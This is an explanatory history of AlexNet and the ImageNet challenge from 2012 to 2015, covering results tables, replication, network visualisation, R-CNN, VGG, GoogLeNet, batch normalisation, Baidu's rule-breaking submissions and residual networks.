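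In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used images of what AlexNet's units responded to as a guide for changing its design, and found variants that performed better on ImageNet.

The network's exact settings are in its source code, which the Computer History Museum released on 20 March 2025 together with Google, which owned the code after buying the team's company. Hsu had first asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020. According to the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), David Bieber led the Google team that worked on the release for five years. Part of the work was finding the right version among many. Much of the code online under the name AlexNet is other people's reconstruction from the paper. The museum describes its package as the original 2012 code, written mainly in CUDA.

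The network learned its filters and image descriptions through training; no one designed them by hand. Layer 7 reduced each photograph to 4,096 numbers, compared with the 524,288 that XRCE had used for each type of descriptor in 2011. The team searched for the training images whose 4,096 numbers were most similar to those of a test photograph. For a dog or an elephant, they found the same kind of animal in a variety of poses, which comparing raw pixels fails to do because the pixels are quite different.

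### The results

Six teams entered the classification task. ImageNet (2012) published the scores of all entries the day after the workshop in Florence. The table gives each team's best result with only the official training images:

| Team | Classification, top-5 error | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto (SuperVision) | 16.4% | 34.2% |
| University of Tokyo (ISI) | 26.2% | 53.6% |
| University of Oxford (VGG) | 27.0% | 50.0% |
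| XRCE and INRIA | 27.1% | did not enter |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% | did not enter |
| INRIA and XRCE (LEAR) | 34.5% | did not enter |

All five other teams used Fisher vectors or a closely related method. Tokyo, Oxford and XRCE used different descriptors, vector lengths and classifier training methods, but finished within one percentage point of each other. So the next improvement to this kind of system was unlikely to improve its result by ten percentage points.

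Some categories remained very hard. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) reports the average error of all entries for each category. The average was 0.2% for geysers but 88% for ladles, and nearly as high for hatchets and spatulas. Five of every six teams in that average used hand-designed features, so it is weak evidence of which categories AlexNet itself found hard.

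For localisation, a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. The box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half the total area the two covered. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the program's box is 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, a ratio of 0.54, which passes. At 40 pixels the ratio is 6,000/14,000 = 0.43, and the answer is wrong even if the name is right.

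Toronto trained a model to predict the corners of the box directly. Oxford and Tokyo used deformable part models, which Russakovsky and colleagues consider the stronger way of finding objects. Naming more objects correctly accounts for some of Toronto's lead, but probably not all of it. The share of images with both name and box correct, divided by the share with the name correct, is about 79% for Toronto and 68% for Oxford.

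AlexNet's 16-point lead in localisation somewhat overstates the advance. Amsterdam won the first localisation contest in 2011 with an error of 42.5%, lower than either of Toronto's rivals achieved in 2012, and did not enter again. AlexNet's error was about eight points lower than Amsterdam's, which is probably a better estimate of the advance. The categories changed between the two years, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

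Toronto did not enter the third task, which was to tell apart 120 breeds of dog when given a box around the animal. Tokyo won with a mean average precision of 32.3 out of 100, ahead of XRCE with 31.0 and the University of Jena with 24.6. Jena's team took hand design as far as finding a dog's head by searching for three circles arranged in a triangle, which stood for the eyes and nose. The team admitted that this did not work on dogs with dark fur.

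### Why sources give different error rates

People quote at least four error rates for AlexNet. They refer to different combinations of networks, training data and test images:

| System | Training images | 2012 validation | 2012 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | official | 18.2% | not scored |
| Average of five networks | official | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| One network with one more convolutional layer | all of ImageNet, then official | 16.6% | not scored |
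| Average of seven networks | five as above, two with all of ImageNet | 15.4% | 15.3% |

The eight-layer network described here had an error of 18.2%. The team averaged the predictions of five similar networks to reach 16.4%, its official result in the category for teams that used only the supplied images. Adding two more networks lowered the error to 15.3%. The team had first trained these two on the full ImageNet release of autumn 2011, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted them to the competition's 1,000 categories. One network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 test images.

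The fair comparison with the runner-up is an error rate of 16.4% against 26.2%, because both teams used the same images and averaged several classifiers. Tokyo, the runner-up, had combined four types of descriptor. Even the single network would have won by about eight points, assuming that its test error was close to its validation error. These errors differed by no more than 0.1 points wherever the team had both.

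### Could the gap have been luck?

A different sample of 100,000 photographs would have given slightly different scores. For an error rate p on N images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N):

- Toronto: √(0.164 × 0.836 / 100,000) = 0.12 percentage points
- Tokyo: √(0.262 × 0.738 / 100,000) = 0.14 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.12² + 0.14²), or about 0.18 points. The difference was 9.75 points, more than 50 times as large. Even a difference of five standard errors would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both teams classified the same photographs. Since hard images tend to be hard for everyone, the real uncertainty is probably smaller than calculated.

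Russakovsky and colleagues also concluded that chance did not explain Toronto's lead over Tokyo, after repeatedly drawing random samples of the test images and rescoring the entries. Their 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate run from 16.04% to 16.80% for Toronto and from 25.71% to 26.65% for Tokyo, almost nine points apart. With a gap this wide, about 400 test images would have been enough to rule out chance at the same confidence level.

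The networks also had lower error rates than earlier systems on other ImageNet images. On the 2010 test set, one network had a top-1 error of 37.5%, compared with 45.7% for the best Fisher vector system. On the set of 10,184 ImageNet categories that XRCE had used earlier, a version with an extra convolutional layer had a top-5 error of 40.9%, while the best published result had been 60.9%.

### How far ahead of the trend?

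Even a gap far too large to be due to chance can be unsurprising if progress was already fast. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how many years of progress at the earlier pace arrived at once. The answer depends on the unit. A percentage point may not be the right one, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which both give more credit for improvements at low error rates.

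The winning errors were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, from which one can reproduce the results:

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 1/error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

The ratio is the number of years the 2012 improvement would have taken at the previous pace. The jump is the ratio minus the one year that actually passed, rounded. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years and concluded that AlexNet did not produce one on any of these measures.

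That conclusion is weakly supported, because the trend is drawn from only the two previous competitions. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". A small difference in the change between those two years would greatly alter the result. If the usual pace had been one point a year, the jump in the first row would be eight years instead of three, and at four points a year it would be little more than one. The new categories of 2011 alone could easily have moved the winning score by a point.

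The best error among the other teams in 2012 was slightly higher than the winning error of 2011, though the 2012 test included more dog breeds. Hand-designed systems had made no visible progress in a year, so this comparison can't be used to estimate how many years they would have needed to reach 16.4%.

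## How vision researchers changed methods, 2012 to 2014

Teams in the 2012 competition received their preliminary results on 8 October, according to ImageNet, and met four days later at a workshop in Florence. The Toronto result had already surprised the organisers. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Li recalled that a student messaged her late one night that one entry stood out, and that they then found it used an algorithm from the 1980s with a couple of tweaks.

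The most detailed account of the workshop comes from an anonymous interview with a vision researcher in *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018). Krizhevsky presented the network to a packed room, and prominent researchers objected that such a method could not work. Someone asked whether the model's answers stayed the same when the image moved. By this account, Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Li then asked LeCun whether these models really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said they were exactly the same.

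The witness was speaking more than five years later and got several figures wrong, such as saying the network had 100 million weights instead of 61 million. The dialogue is probably not exact either. The main complaint in the account is that people who build a vision system should be able to explain why each part is there. That complaint is still believable, because reviewers had rejected LeCun's paper for a similar reason.

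Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, also report a vigorous debate at the workshop. They say the central issue was whether success at naming the object in an ImageNet photograph would carry over to finding objects in PASCAL VOC images. A sceptic could accept that Toronto's lead was not luck but still point out that it came from one team, on one collection of photographs, in a task where most of the score depended on a single label.

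### Repeating the result

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University rebuilt AlexNet and got a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, compared with 18.2% for the original. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) reports that a copy built at Berkeley got 42.9% of its first guesses wrong, compared with 40.7% for the original, and attributes much of the difference to leaving out the random colour changes during training. These replications ruled out the possibility that the result depended on something peculiar to Krizhevsky's own computer, but they were not fully independent, because both groups built on his code and the Berkeley group thanked him for his help.

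The 2013 competition attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task, 16 beat the 26.2% error of the 2012 runner-up, and nine beat Toronto's 16.4%. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%, much larger improvements than years of work on Fisher vectors had produced.

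Clarifai, a company that Zeiler founded, won the 2013 classification task by averaging several large networks. Its error was 11.7%, or 11.2% with extra training images. The test had not changed since 2012, so the drop from 16.4% was a real improvement. A New York University team that included LeCun and Fergus won the localisation task with a network called OverFeat. Its error was 30.0%, compared with Toronto's 34.2% the year before.

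### Seeing what a layer responds to

Other teams could now build such networks but could explain little about how they worked. Zeiler and Fergus called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, because it left trial and error as the only way to improve a design. Filters in the first layer are easy to inspect because they apply directly to pixels, but filters in later layers apply to the outputs of other filters, which mean little to a person. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* describes a way to trace a later unit's response back to the pixels that caused it.

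The program first runs an image through the network, picks one strong response in some layer, and sets all other responses in that layer to zero. It then undoes the network's operations one by one. A single row of pixels is enough to show how. Take the row 0 0 10 0 0 0, which has a bright line in column 3, and the filter −1 2 −1. The filter gives −10 20 −10 0, the ReLU turns this into 0 20 0 0, and pooling in pairs leaves 20 0. The way back has three steps:

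1. Unpooling. Pooling discards the position of the 20, so the program recorded on the way up that it came from the second place in its pair. It now puts the number back there, which gives 0 20 0 0.
2. Rectifying. The program applies the ReLU again, which changes nothing here.
3. Filtering in reverse. The program multiplies the 20 by each of the filter's weights and places the results on the three pixels that the filter had covered. This gives 0 −20 40 −20 0 0, a bright line in column 3 with dark pixels on either side.

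A row with the line in column 2 gives the same pooled values, 20 0, but the program records the first place, so the reconstruction is −20 40 −20 0 0 0, with the line back in column 2. The reconstruction therefore depends on the image as well as the filters. It shows what a unit responded to in one photograph, which may be only part of what it can respond to, so Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest responses for each filter they examined.

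Second-layer filters responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer filters responded to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer filters responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer filters responded to whole keyboards or dogs in various poses. The reconstructions showed that one fifth-layer filter was responding to the grass in the background of its nine image patches, which otherwise seemed to have nothing in common.

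Two further experiments were relevant to objections raised in Florence. In the first, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images. Small changes had a large effect on the first layer's output but much less on the seventh layer's. The network's final answer was stable under shifts and changes of size, but generally not under rotation. In the second, they slid a grey square across photographs to see whether the network recognised the object or only its surroundings. The probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the object. When it covered a Pomeranian's face, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. They showed results for only three photographs, too few to establish how often a network relies on the background.

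Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve AlexNet's design. The pictures showed that its first layer had many filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for those in between, and that moving the filters four pixels at a time caused distortions in the second layer. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The error of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. They also stopped splitting the network between two graphics cards, which may account for some of the gain.

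Zeiler and Fergus also removed layers from AlexNet to see which parts mattered. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised the top-5 error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing layers 6 and 7, which hold about nine tenths of the weights, raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%. They concluded that a network needs a certain depth and that no single part is decisive.

### Reusing the features on other tasks

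To test whether the network's features were useful beyond ImageNet, researchers used them in place of SIFT. They ran each photograph through the trained network and took the 4,096 outputs of layer 6 or 7 as a description of the image. They then trained a linear classifier on these descriptions, using the new task's labels. The network's weights stayed fixed, so a small dataset only needed enough examples to train the classifier.

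Caltech 101 was a good test of features learned from ImageNet, because convolutional networks had done badly on it in 2009. With 30 training images per category, a network that Zeiler and Fergus trained from scratch classified 46.5% of the test images correctly. After they removed the 44 Caltech images that were also in ImageNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with only a new classifier on top, reached 86.5%. The best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features, had reached 84.3%. The small number of photographs in Caltech 101 no longer mattered much, since the network could learn its features from ImageNet.

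The advantage was larger on Caltech 256, a harder collection with more categories. With six training images per category, the reused features beat the best earlier result, which used 60.

Donahue and colleagues tried tasks further from ImageNet. They trained a classifier on Amazon's product pictures of office objects and tested it on webcam photographs. It got 11% right using SURF, a hand-designed descriptor similar to SIFT, and 52% using the network's features. In sorting photographs into 397 kinds of scene, such as diners and mosques, the network's features gave an accuracy of 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for a combination of many hand-designed features, even though the network had learned to name objects rather than places. They also replaced only the image features in an existing program that recognises birds by first locating their body parts, and its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.0%.

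The widest comparison came from a group in Stockholm. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested features from OverFeat on a series of tasks chosen to be less and less like the one it was trained for. They began with the network's features and a simple classifier or distance measure, then added further processing. For classification, this mainly meant training on cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each image. For finding other pictures of the same object, it included comparing parts of images separately. Some of their scores, all out of 100, were:

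| Task | Best earlier method | Network features | With further processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as glasses | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Same building, Paris | 78.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
| Same building, Oxford | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
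| Same sculpture | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |

In their simplest form, the network's features performed worse than the earlier methods on six of these eight tasks, but with further processing they performed better on six. The last column is probably the fairer comparison, because the earlier methods had also had years of tuning. Still, replacing those methods took more work than the paper's title suggests.

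The network's two losses make sense. SIFT was designed for this kind of matching, and telling one Oxford building from another depends on fine details that a network can ignore when naming a category. The sculptures are smooth and offer little texture to identify them by. Razavian and colleagues also made this comparison easier for the network by leaving out methods that check whether matching points in two images fit together geometrically.

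Results on PASCAL VOC were mixed at first. Zeiler and Fergus put a new classifier on their network for the 2012 classification task and scored 79.0, behind the 82.2 of the best hand-designed system. They won only five of the 20 classes. VOC photographs often show several objects, but their classifier assumed one per image. The task also tested classification, while the argument in Florence had been about detection.

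### Object detection took longer

In object detection, a program has to draw a box around every object of every class. Programs are usually scored by average precision, which is calculated for each class after ranking the boxes by the program's confidence in them. Suppose the test photographs contain two cars, and a program returns three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 when the program finds the first car and 0.67 when it finds the second, for an average of 0.83. If the program had missed the second car, that car would have counted as 0 and the average would have been 0.5. Mean average precision is the average over all classes, usually multiplied by 100. Competitions use slightly different formulas based on the same principle.

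The ImageNet competition added a detection task with 200 classes in 2013. The University of Amsterdam won with a score of 22.6, using a largely hand-designed system. A program called selective search proposed regions of the image that might contain an object, and the system described each region with colour descriptors and a spatial pyramid. Only at the end did the team use a convolutional network, which they ran on the whole image to adjust the regions' scores.

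Other teams relied more heavily on networks and did worse. Girshick and colleagues list five entries, including Amsterdam's, that used convolutional networks in some way, with scores from 1.0 to 22.6. One difficulty was locating objects precisely. A unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to an area of 195 by 195 pixels, most of the input, and neighbouring units are 32 pixels apart, too coarse for drawing accurate boxes. Labelled boxes were also much scarcer than labelled photographs.

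Girshick and his colleagues at Berkeley solved both problems with a system called R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features". It handles an image in four steps:

1. Selective search proposes about 2,000 regions, without regard to class.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through AlexNet, which gives 4,096 numbers.
3. A linear SVM for each class scores every region.
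4. If two regions overlap heavily and have the same class, the program keeps only the one with the higher score.

The network no longer has to locate objects, because the regions provide candidate positions. To make up for the shortage of boxes, the team first trained the network on the ImageNet competition's 1.2 million labelled photographs. They then replaced its last layer with one for the 20 VOC classes plus background, and continued training on regions from VOC images at a tenth of the original learning rate. The low rate keeps this second stage, called fine-tuning, from erasing what the network has already learned.

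Progress on VOC detection had been slow from 2010 to 2012. The scores on the 2010 test images were:

| System | Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG | 33.4 |
| Amsterdam | SIFT and colour, in visual words | 35.1 |
| Best earlier system (SegDPM) | part model combined with segmentation | 40.4 |
| R-CNN | network | 50.2 |
| R-CNN with corrected boxes | network | 53.7 |

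The comparison with the Amsterdam system is the most informative because both systems used selective search and so considered the same kind of regions. Amsterdam also had the more powerful, nonlinear classifier, so the 15-point difference must come mostly from R-CNN's features and their training. On the 2007 images, the part model scored 33.7, while R-CNN scored 46.2 without fine-tuning and 54.2 with it. More than half of R-CNN's lead therefore came from features the network had learned from ImageNet alone.

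R-CNN clearly answered the question raised in Florence, although doing so took a year and some ingenuity. It was slow, taking 13 seconds per image on a graphics card, and it still depended on selective search, which was not trained by backpropagation. Its mean average precision on the ImageNet detection images was 31.4%, nearly nine points higher than the 2013 winner's, but the result came too late to enter that year's contest.

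### How much of the 2014 gain came from data

In 2014 the best detection entry came from Google, whose team had built the deeper network GoogLeNet. It scored 43.9, almost twice the winning score of 2013. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the organisers had enlarged the detection training set and Google had also trained on the classification images, which the 2014 rules allowed in a separate track.

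Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the effect of the data from systems that teams had trained both with and without it:

| Change in training data | System | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection set of 2014 instead of 2013 | Amsterdam, 2013 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 3.7 |
| Detection set of 2014 instead of 2013 | R-CNN | 31.4 | 34.5 | 3.1 |
| Classification images added | NEC, 2013 | 19.6 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
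| Classification images added | Amsterdam, 2014 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 3.4 |

The smaller gains for each change add up to 4.4 points and the larger ones to 7.1, so extra data would explain between a fifth and a third of the 21.3-point increase, and better methods the rest. The entries that used only the supplied detection data also suggest that better methods explain most of the increase. The best of these in 2014, a system based on R-CNN from the National University of Singapore, scored 37.2. That is 14.6 points above the 2013 winner, or about 11 after subtracting the effect of the larger detection set.

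These estimates assume that Google's network gained about as much from the additional images as the systems in the table did, but it could have gained more. R-CNN depended on the classification images to learn its features, and there is no score for it without them, so the effects of data and method are hard to separate completely.

### Shared code and new employers

Razavian and colleagues open their paper with a scene in a vision group's coffee room. Someone mentions the recent successes of deep learning, someone else is sceptical, and a third person leaves dejected for lack of time, labelled images and the skill to program graphics cards. Shared software removed much of this difficulty. Krizhevsky had released cuda-convnet as open source, but it required a suitable graphics card. The Berkeley group's program, also called DeCAF, ran trained networks on ordinary processors at about 40 images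 a second. The group released the weights of its trained network along with the code, so a laboratory could now use the features without training a network.

Berkeley's next program, Caffe, could also train networks quickly. Girshick and his colleagues used it to fine-tune R-CNN for the 200 ImageNet classes in 13 hours on one graphics card. At least four teams in the 2014 competition built on Caffe or cited it, including Oxford's VGG group, which won the localisation task.

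Companies hired many of the people who knew how to build these networks. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up a company, DNNresearch (Thorpe, 2019), in 2012, and Google bought it in March 2013. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* reports that Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the company and the university. Google had also recently given his research group $600,000. The organisers' lists of entrants show that Google's winning team in 2014 included Yangqing Jia, who had entered for Berkeley in 2013, and Pierre Sermanet, who had worked on OverFeat in New York.

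### Dating the change

The competition entries are the clearest record of when researchers switched to convolutional networks. One of six classification teams used them in 2012, most did in 2013, and almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014. However, competitors are likely to switch sooner than other researchers because they can see from the results when their methods are losing.

Citation counts are less helpful for tracing this change. Cardon and colleagues compared how often researchers cited papers on neural networks and papers on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. They found that citations to neural network papers overtook those to symbolic AI papers in the mid-1990s, long before vision researchers took up neural networks. The comparison covers all fields, and it would not show a vision researcher's switch from Fisher vectors to neural networks, since neither method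 is symbolic.

Computer vision seems to have been in transition in 2013. In slides presented that June, LeCun called deep learning the hottest topic in the field but noted resistance from the many researchers whose main work was designing features. The leading American vision conference that year gave its best paper award to a fast way of detecting 100,000 classes of object with deformable part models. Within months, Girshick and his colleagues compared this method with R-CNN. With 10,000 additional classes, the prize-winning method took five minutes per image and scored about 16 on VOC 2007. They calculated that R-CNN could score 10,000 classes in about a minute and would keep its score of 59.

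The change could be painful for established researchers. Pascal Fua, a professor in Lausanne, told CVPR Daily (2020) that 2012 felt like "a major tsunami". As a doctoral student he had heard that neural networks did not work and that he should leave them alone, so he knew very little about them. Now LeCun and a few others were saying that the wave would sweep people like him away. After a couple of difficult years, Fua found that much of his older knowledge was still useful and began building the geometry of multiple camera views into deep networks.

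## Deeper networks and the end of the competition, 2014 to 2017

Once nearly every team used a convolutional network, the competition tested which design worked best. The winning top-5 error fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015, 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017 Overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,000 classes and 1,431,167 images, the same totals as in 2012, so these scores should be comparable.

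The winning entries averaged the predictions of several networks, which lowers the error even if none of the networks has a new design. One therefore has to look at the error of a single network to see what a new design contributed.

### Stacks of small filters

AlexNet's first layer had filters 11 pixels wide. Oxford's VGG group, which came second in 2014, used almost nothing but 3 by 3 filters and added more layers. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) compared networks of 11 to 19 layers that were otherwise as similar as possible.

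Small filters can cover a large area if they are stacked. A unit in the first layer receives input from 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer combines 3 by 3 of these units, each shifted by one pixel, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels. A unit in the third depends on 7 by 7, the same area as a single 7 by 7 filter. If every layer has C feature maps as its input and C as its output, the numbers of weights are:

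- Three layers of 3 by 3 filters: 3 × (3 × 3 × C × C) = 27C²
- One layer of 7 by 7 filters: 7 × 7 × C × C = 49C²

With 256 feature maps, a stack of three 3 by 3 layers has 1.8 million weights, while a single 7 by 7 layer covering the same area has 3.2 million. The stack also applies the ReLU three times instead of once, so it can compute more complicated functions of the same input. In one test, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers with a single 5 by 5 layer, and the top-1 error rose by seven percentage points.

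Adding layers lowered the error, but the gains levelled off at 16 layers. With training images of one fixed size, the top-5 error on the validation images was 10.4% for 11 layers, 9.9% for 13, 8.8% for 16 and 9.0% for 19. Training on images of varying size lowered the error to 8.1% for 16 layers and 8.0% for 19. Response normalisation, which had lowered AlexNet's error by 1.2 points, made no difference.

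It was hard to start training the deeper networks, so the team first trained the 11-layer network and used some of its weights as starting values for the others. They later found that well-chosen random weights would also have worked. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four graphics cards.

VGG's competition entry averaged the outputs of seven networks and had an error of 7.3%. After the deadline, the group finished training its best designs on images of varying size, and one of these networks alone had an error of 7.0% on the test images.

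### Filters side by side

Google named its winning network of 2014 GoogLeNet in honour of LeCun's LeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) describes a network of 22 layers built mostly from nine "Inception modules". Each module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and max pooling to the same input, then joins the resulting feature maps into one output, so the team did not have to choose one filter size for a layer.

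A 1 by 1 filter may seem pointless, but it has a weight for every feature map. At each position it computes a weighted sum across all the maps, so a few such filters can condense many maps into a few. The first module receives 192 feature maps and has 32 filters of 5 by 5. The weights for this branch would be:

- Applied directly: 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600
- After sixteen 1 by 1 filters: (192 × 16) + (5 × 5 × 16 × 32) = 15,872

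The number of multiplications falls by the same factor of almost ten, because the program uses each weight once at every position.

Google saved even more weights at the end of the network. AlexNet had 96% of its weights in three fully connected layers. GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 feature maps over all positions and then needs only one fully connected layer. Szegedy and colleagues write that GoogLeNet had a twelfth of AlexNet's weights, but the layer sizes they list add up to about 6.8 million, which is closer to a ninth. VGG's networks had between 133 and 144 million.

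The team worried that corrections would not reach the early layers, so they attached two small extra classifiers partway up the network. During training, they added 30% of each classifier's loss to the total loss, so that some corrections had a shorter path to the early layers. The team removed both classifiers before testing.

The 6.7% came from averaging seven networks over 144 crops, or cut-out views, of each photograph. Szegedy and colleagues measured how much this helped on the validation images:

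| Networks | Crops per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.07% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.15% |
| 1 | 144 | 7.89% |
| 7 | 1 | 8.09% |
| 7 | 144 | 6.67% |

Averaging removed a third of the errors but required running a network 1,008 times for each photograph. The second row is fairly compared with AlexNet, which had an error of 18.2% with one network and ten crops, so the error of a single network had halved in two years.

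It is less clear which of Google's ideas made its network successful. Szegedy and colleagues started from a theory about networks with few connections, but warned that the theory might not explain the design's success. They also changed how they sampled training images in the months before the competition, and could not say which sampling method worked best.

### Batch normalisation

In early 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which made deep networks easier to train. Whenever backpropagation changes the weights of one layer, the numbers arriving at the next layer change too, and in a deep network these changes can build up. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of images:

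y = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Suppose a feature has the values 10, 10, 30 and 30 for four images. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, so the rescaled values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a change in an earlier layer doubles all four values, the mean and standard deviation also double, and the rescaled values stay the same. Backpropagation adjusts γ and β along with the other weights, so the network can learn a different scale if that is useful. During testing, the program uses a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated during training, so the answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

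A single Inception network with batch normalisation had an error of 5.8%, compared with 7.9% for GoogLeNet. Only part of the improvement came from the normalisation, because the two networks also differed in other ways. Averaging the predictions of several such networks lowered the error to 4.8%. Microsoft had meanwhile reached 4.9%, also by averaging, using networks with a modified ReLU and better starting weights. Its paper had "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title. Both averaged scores came from the evaluation server, outside the competition.

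### Baidu's 200 submissions

Baidu, the Chinese search company, also competed for the lowest error. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) described large networks trained on a purpose-built supercomputer with high-resolution photographs and many altered copies. According to AIwire (2015), Baidu's error fell from 5.98% to 4.58% over successive versions, while Microsoft and Google published scores in between. The 4.58% came from averaging six networks, the best of which had an error of 5.40% on its own.

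On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that an unnamed group had got round the server's limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). In a second statement, on 2 June, they named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that period. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

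The ImageNet organisers explained that a team with this many attempts could pick the best of many nearly identical systems and use the test scores to decide what to develop next. They expected the advantage to be "small but potentially significant". Baidu's lead over Google was also small, at 0.24 percentage points, or 240 of the 100,000 test images.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months, because any new Baidu system might build on what the team had learned from the test images. The 4.58% had never been a competition entry, and the organisers did not cancel it in their statement, although newspapers called their response a disqualification. The team withdrew the paper in July, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

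Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised but argued that the limit applied to each person. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes his calculation that the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions between them. But even then, five people could have made only ten submissions a week, far fewer than the team made in those five days in March, and his argument does not explain why they needed 30 accounts.

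Baidu's inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed him. Its statement did not name him, but Chen reported in *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* that the company had identified Wu as the team's leader.

### Residual connections

By December 2015 a single network had a lower error than Baidu's average of six. The network came from Microsoft, where researchers had been studying why adding layers eventually made networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without a small change to the design. The table gives their top-1 error on the validation images:

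| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network did worse, and overfitting was not the reason, because its training error was also higher than the shallower network's throughout.

This is odd, because a 34-layer network with the same training error as the trained 18-layer network certainly exists. One could build it by copying the 18-layer network and setting the 16 additional layers to pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent failed to find this solution or any other as good.

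Microsoft's change made it easy for layers to pass on their input. In a residual network, a shortcut carries the input x of every two or three layers past them and adds it to their output F(x):

y = F(x) + x

The layers then only have to learn the difference, or residual, between their input and the desired output. Suppose two layers have one unit each, with weights of 0.1, and the input is 5. Without the shortcut, they output 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the input is nearly lost. With it, they output 5 + 0.05 = 5.05. To pass on exactly 5, plain layers need two weights whose product is 1, while residual layers only need weights of zero. The shortcut has no weights and adds almost no computing time.

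The shortcut also helps backpropagation. In the example, the derivative dy/dx is 0.01 for the plain layers and 1.01 with the shortcut. Over ten such blocks, the plain layers shrink a correction to almost nothing, while the blocks with shortcuts leave it about the same size. However, He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to have been the problem in their plain networks, because these used batch normalisation and their gradients were of a healthy size when checked. Training for three times as long did not help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later research.

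"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reported evidence that residual layers make small corrections. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the layers' outputs were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. But adding layers eventually raised the test error, from 6.43% with 110 layers to 7.93% with 1,202. The larger network had a training error below 0.1%, and it probably did worse on the test images because it was too large for a training set of 50,000 images.

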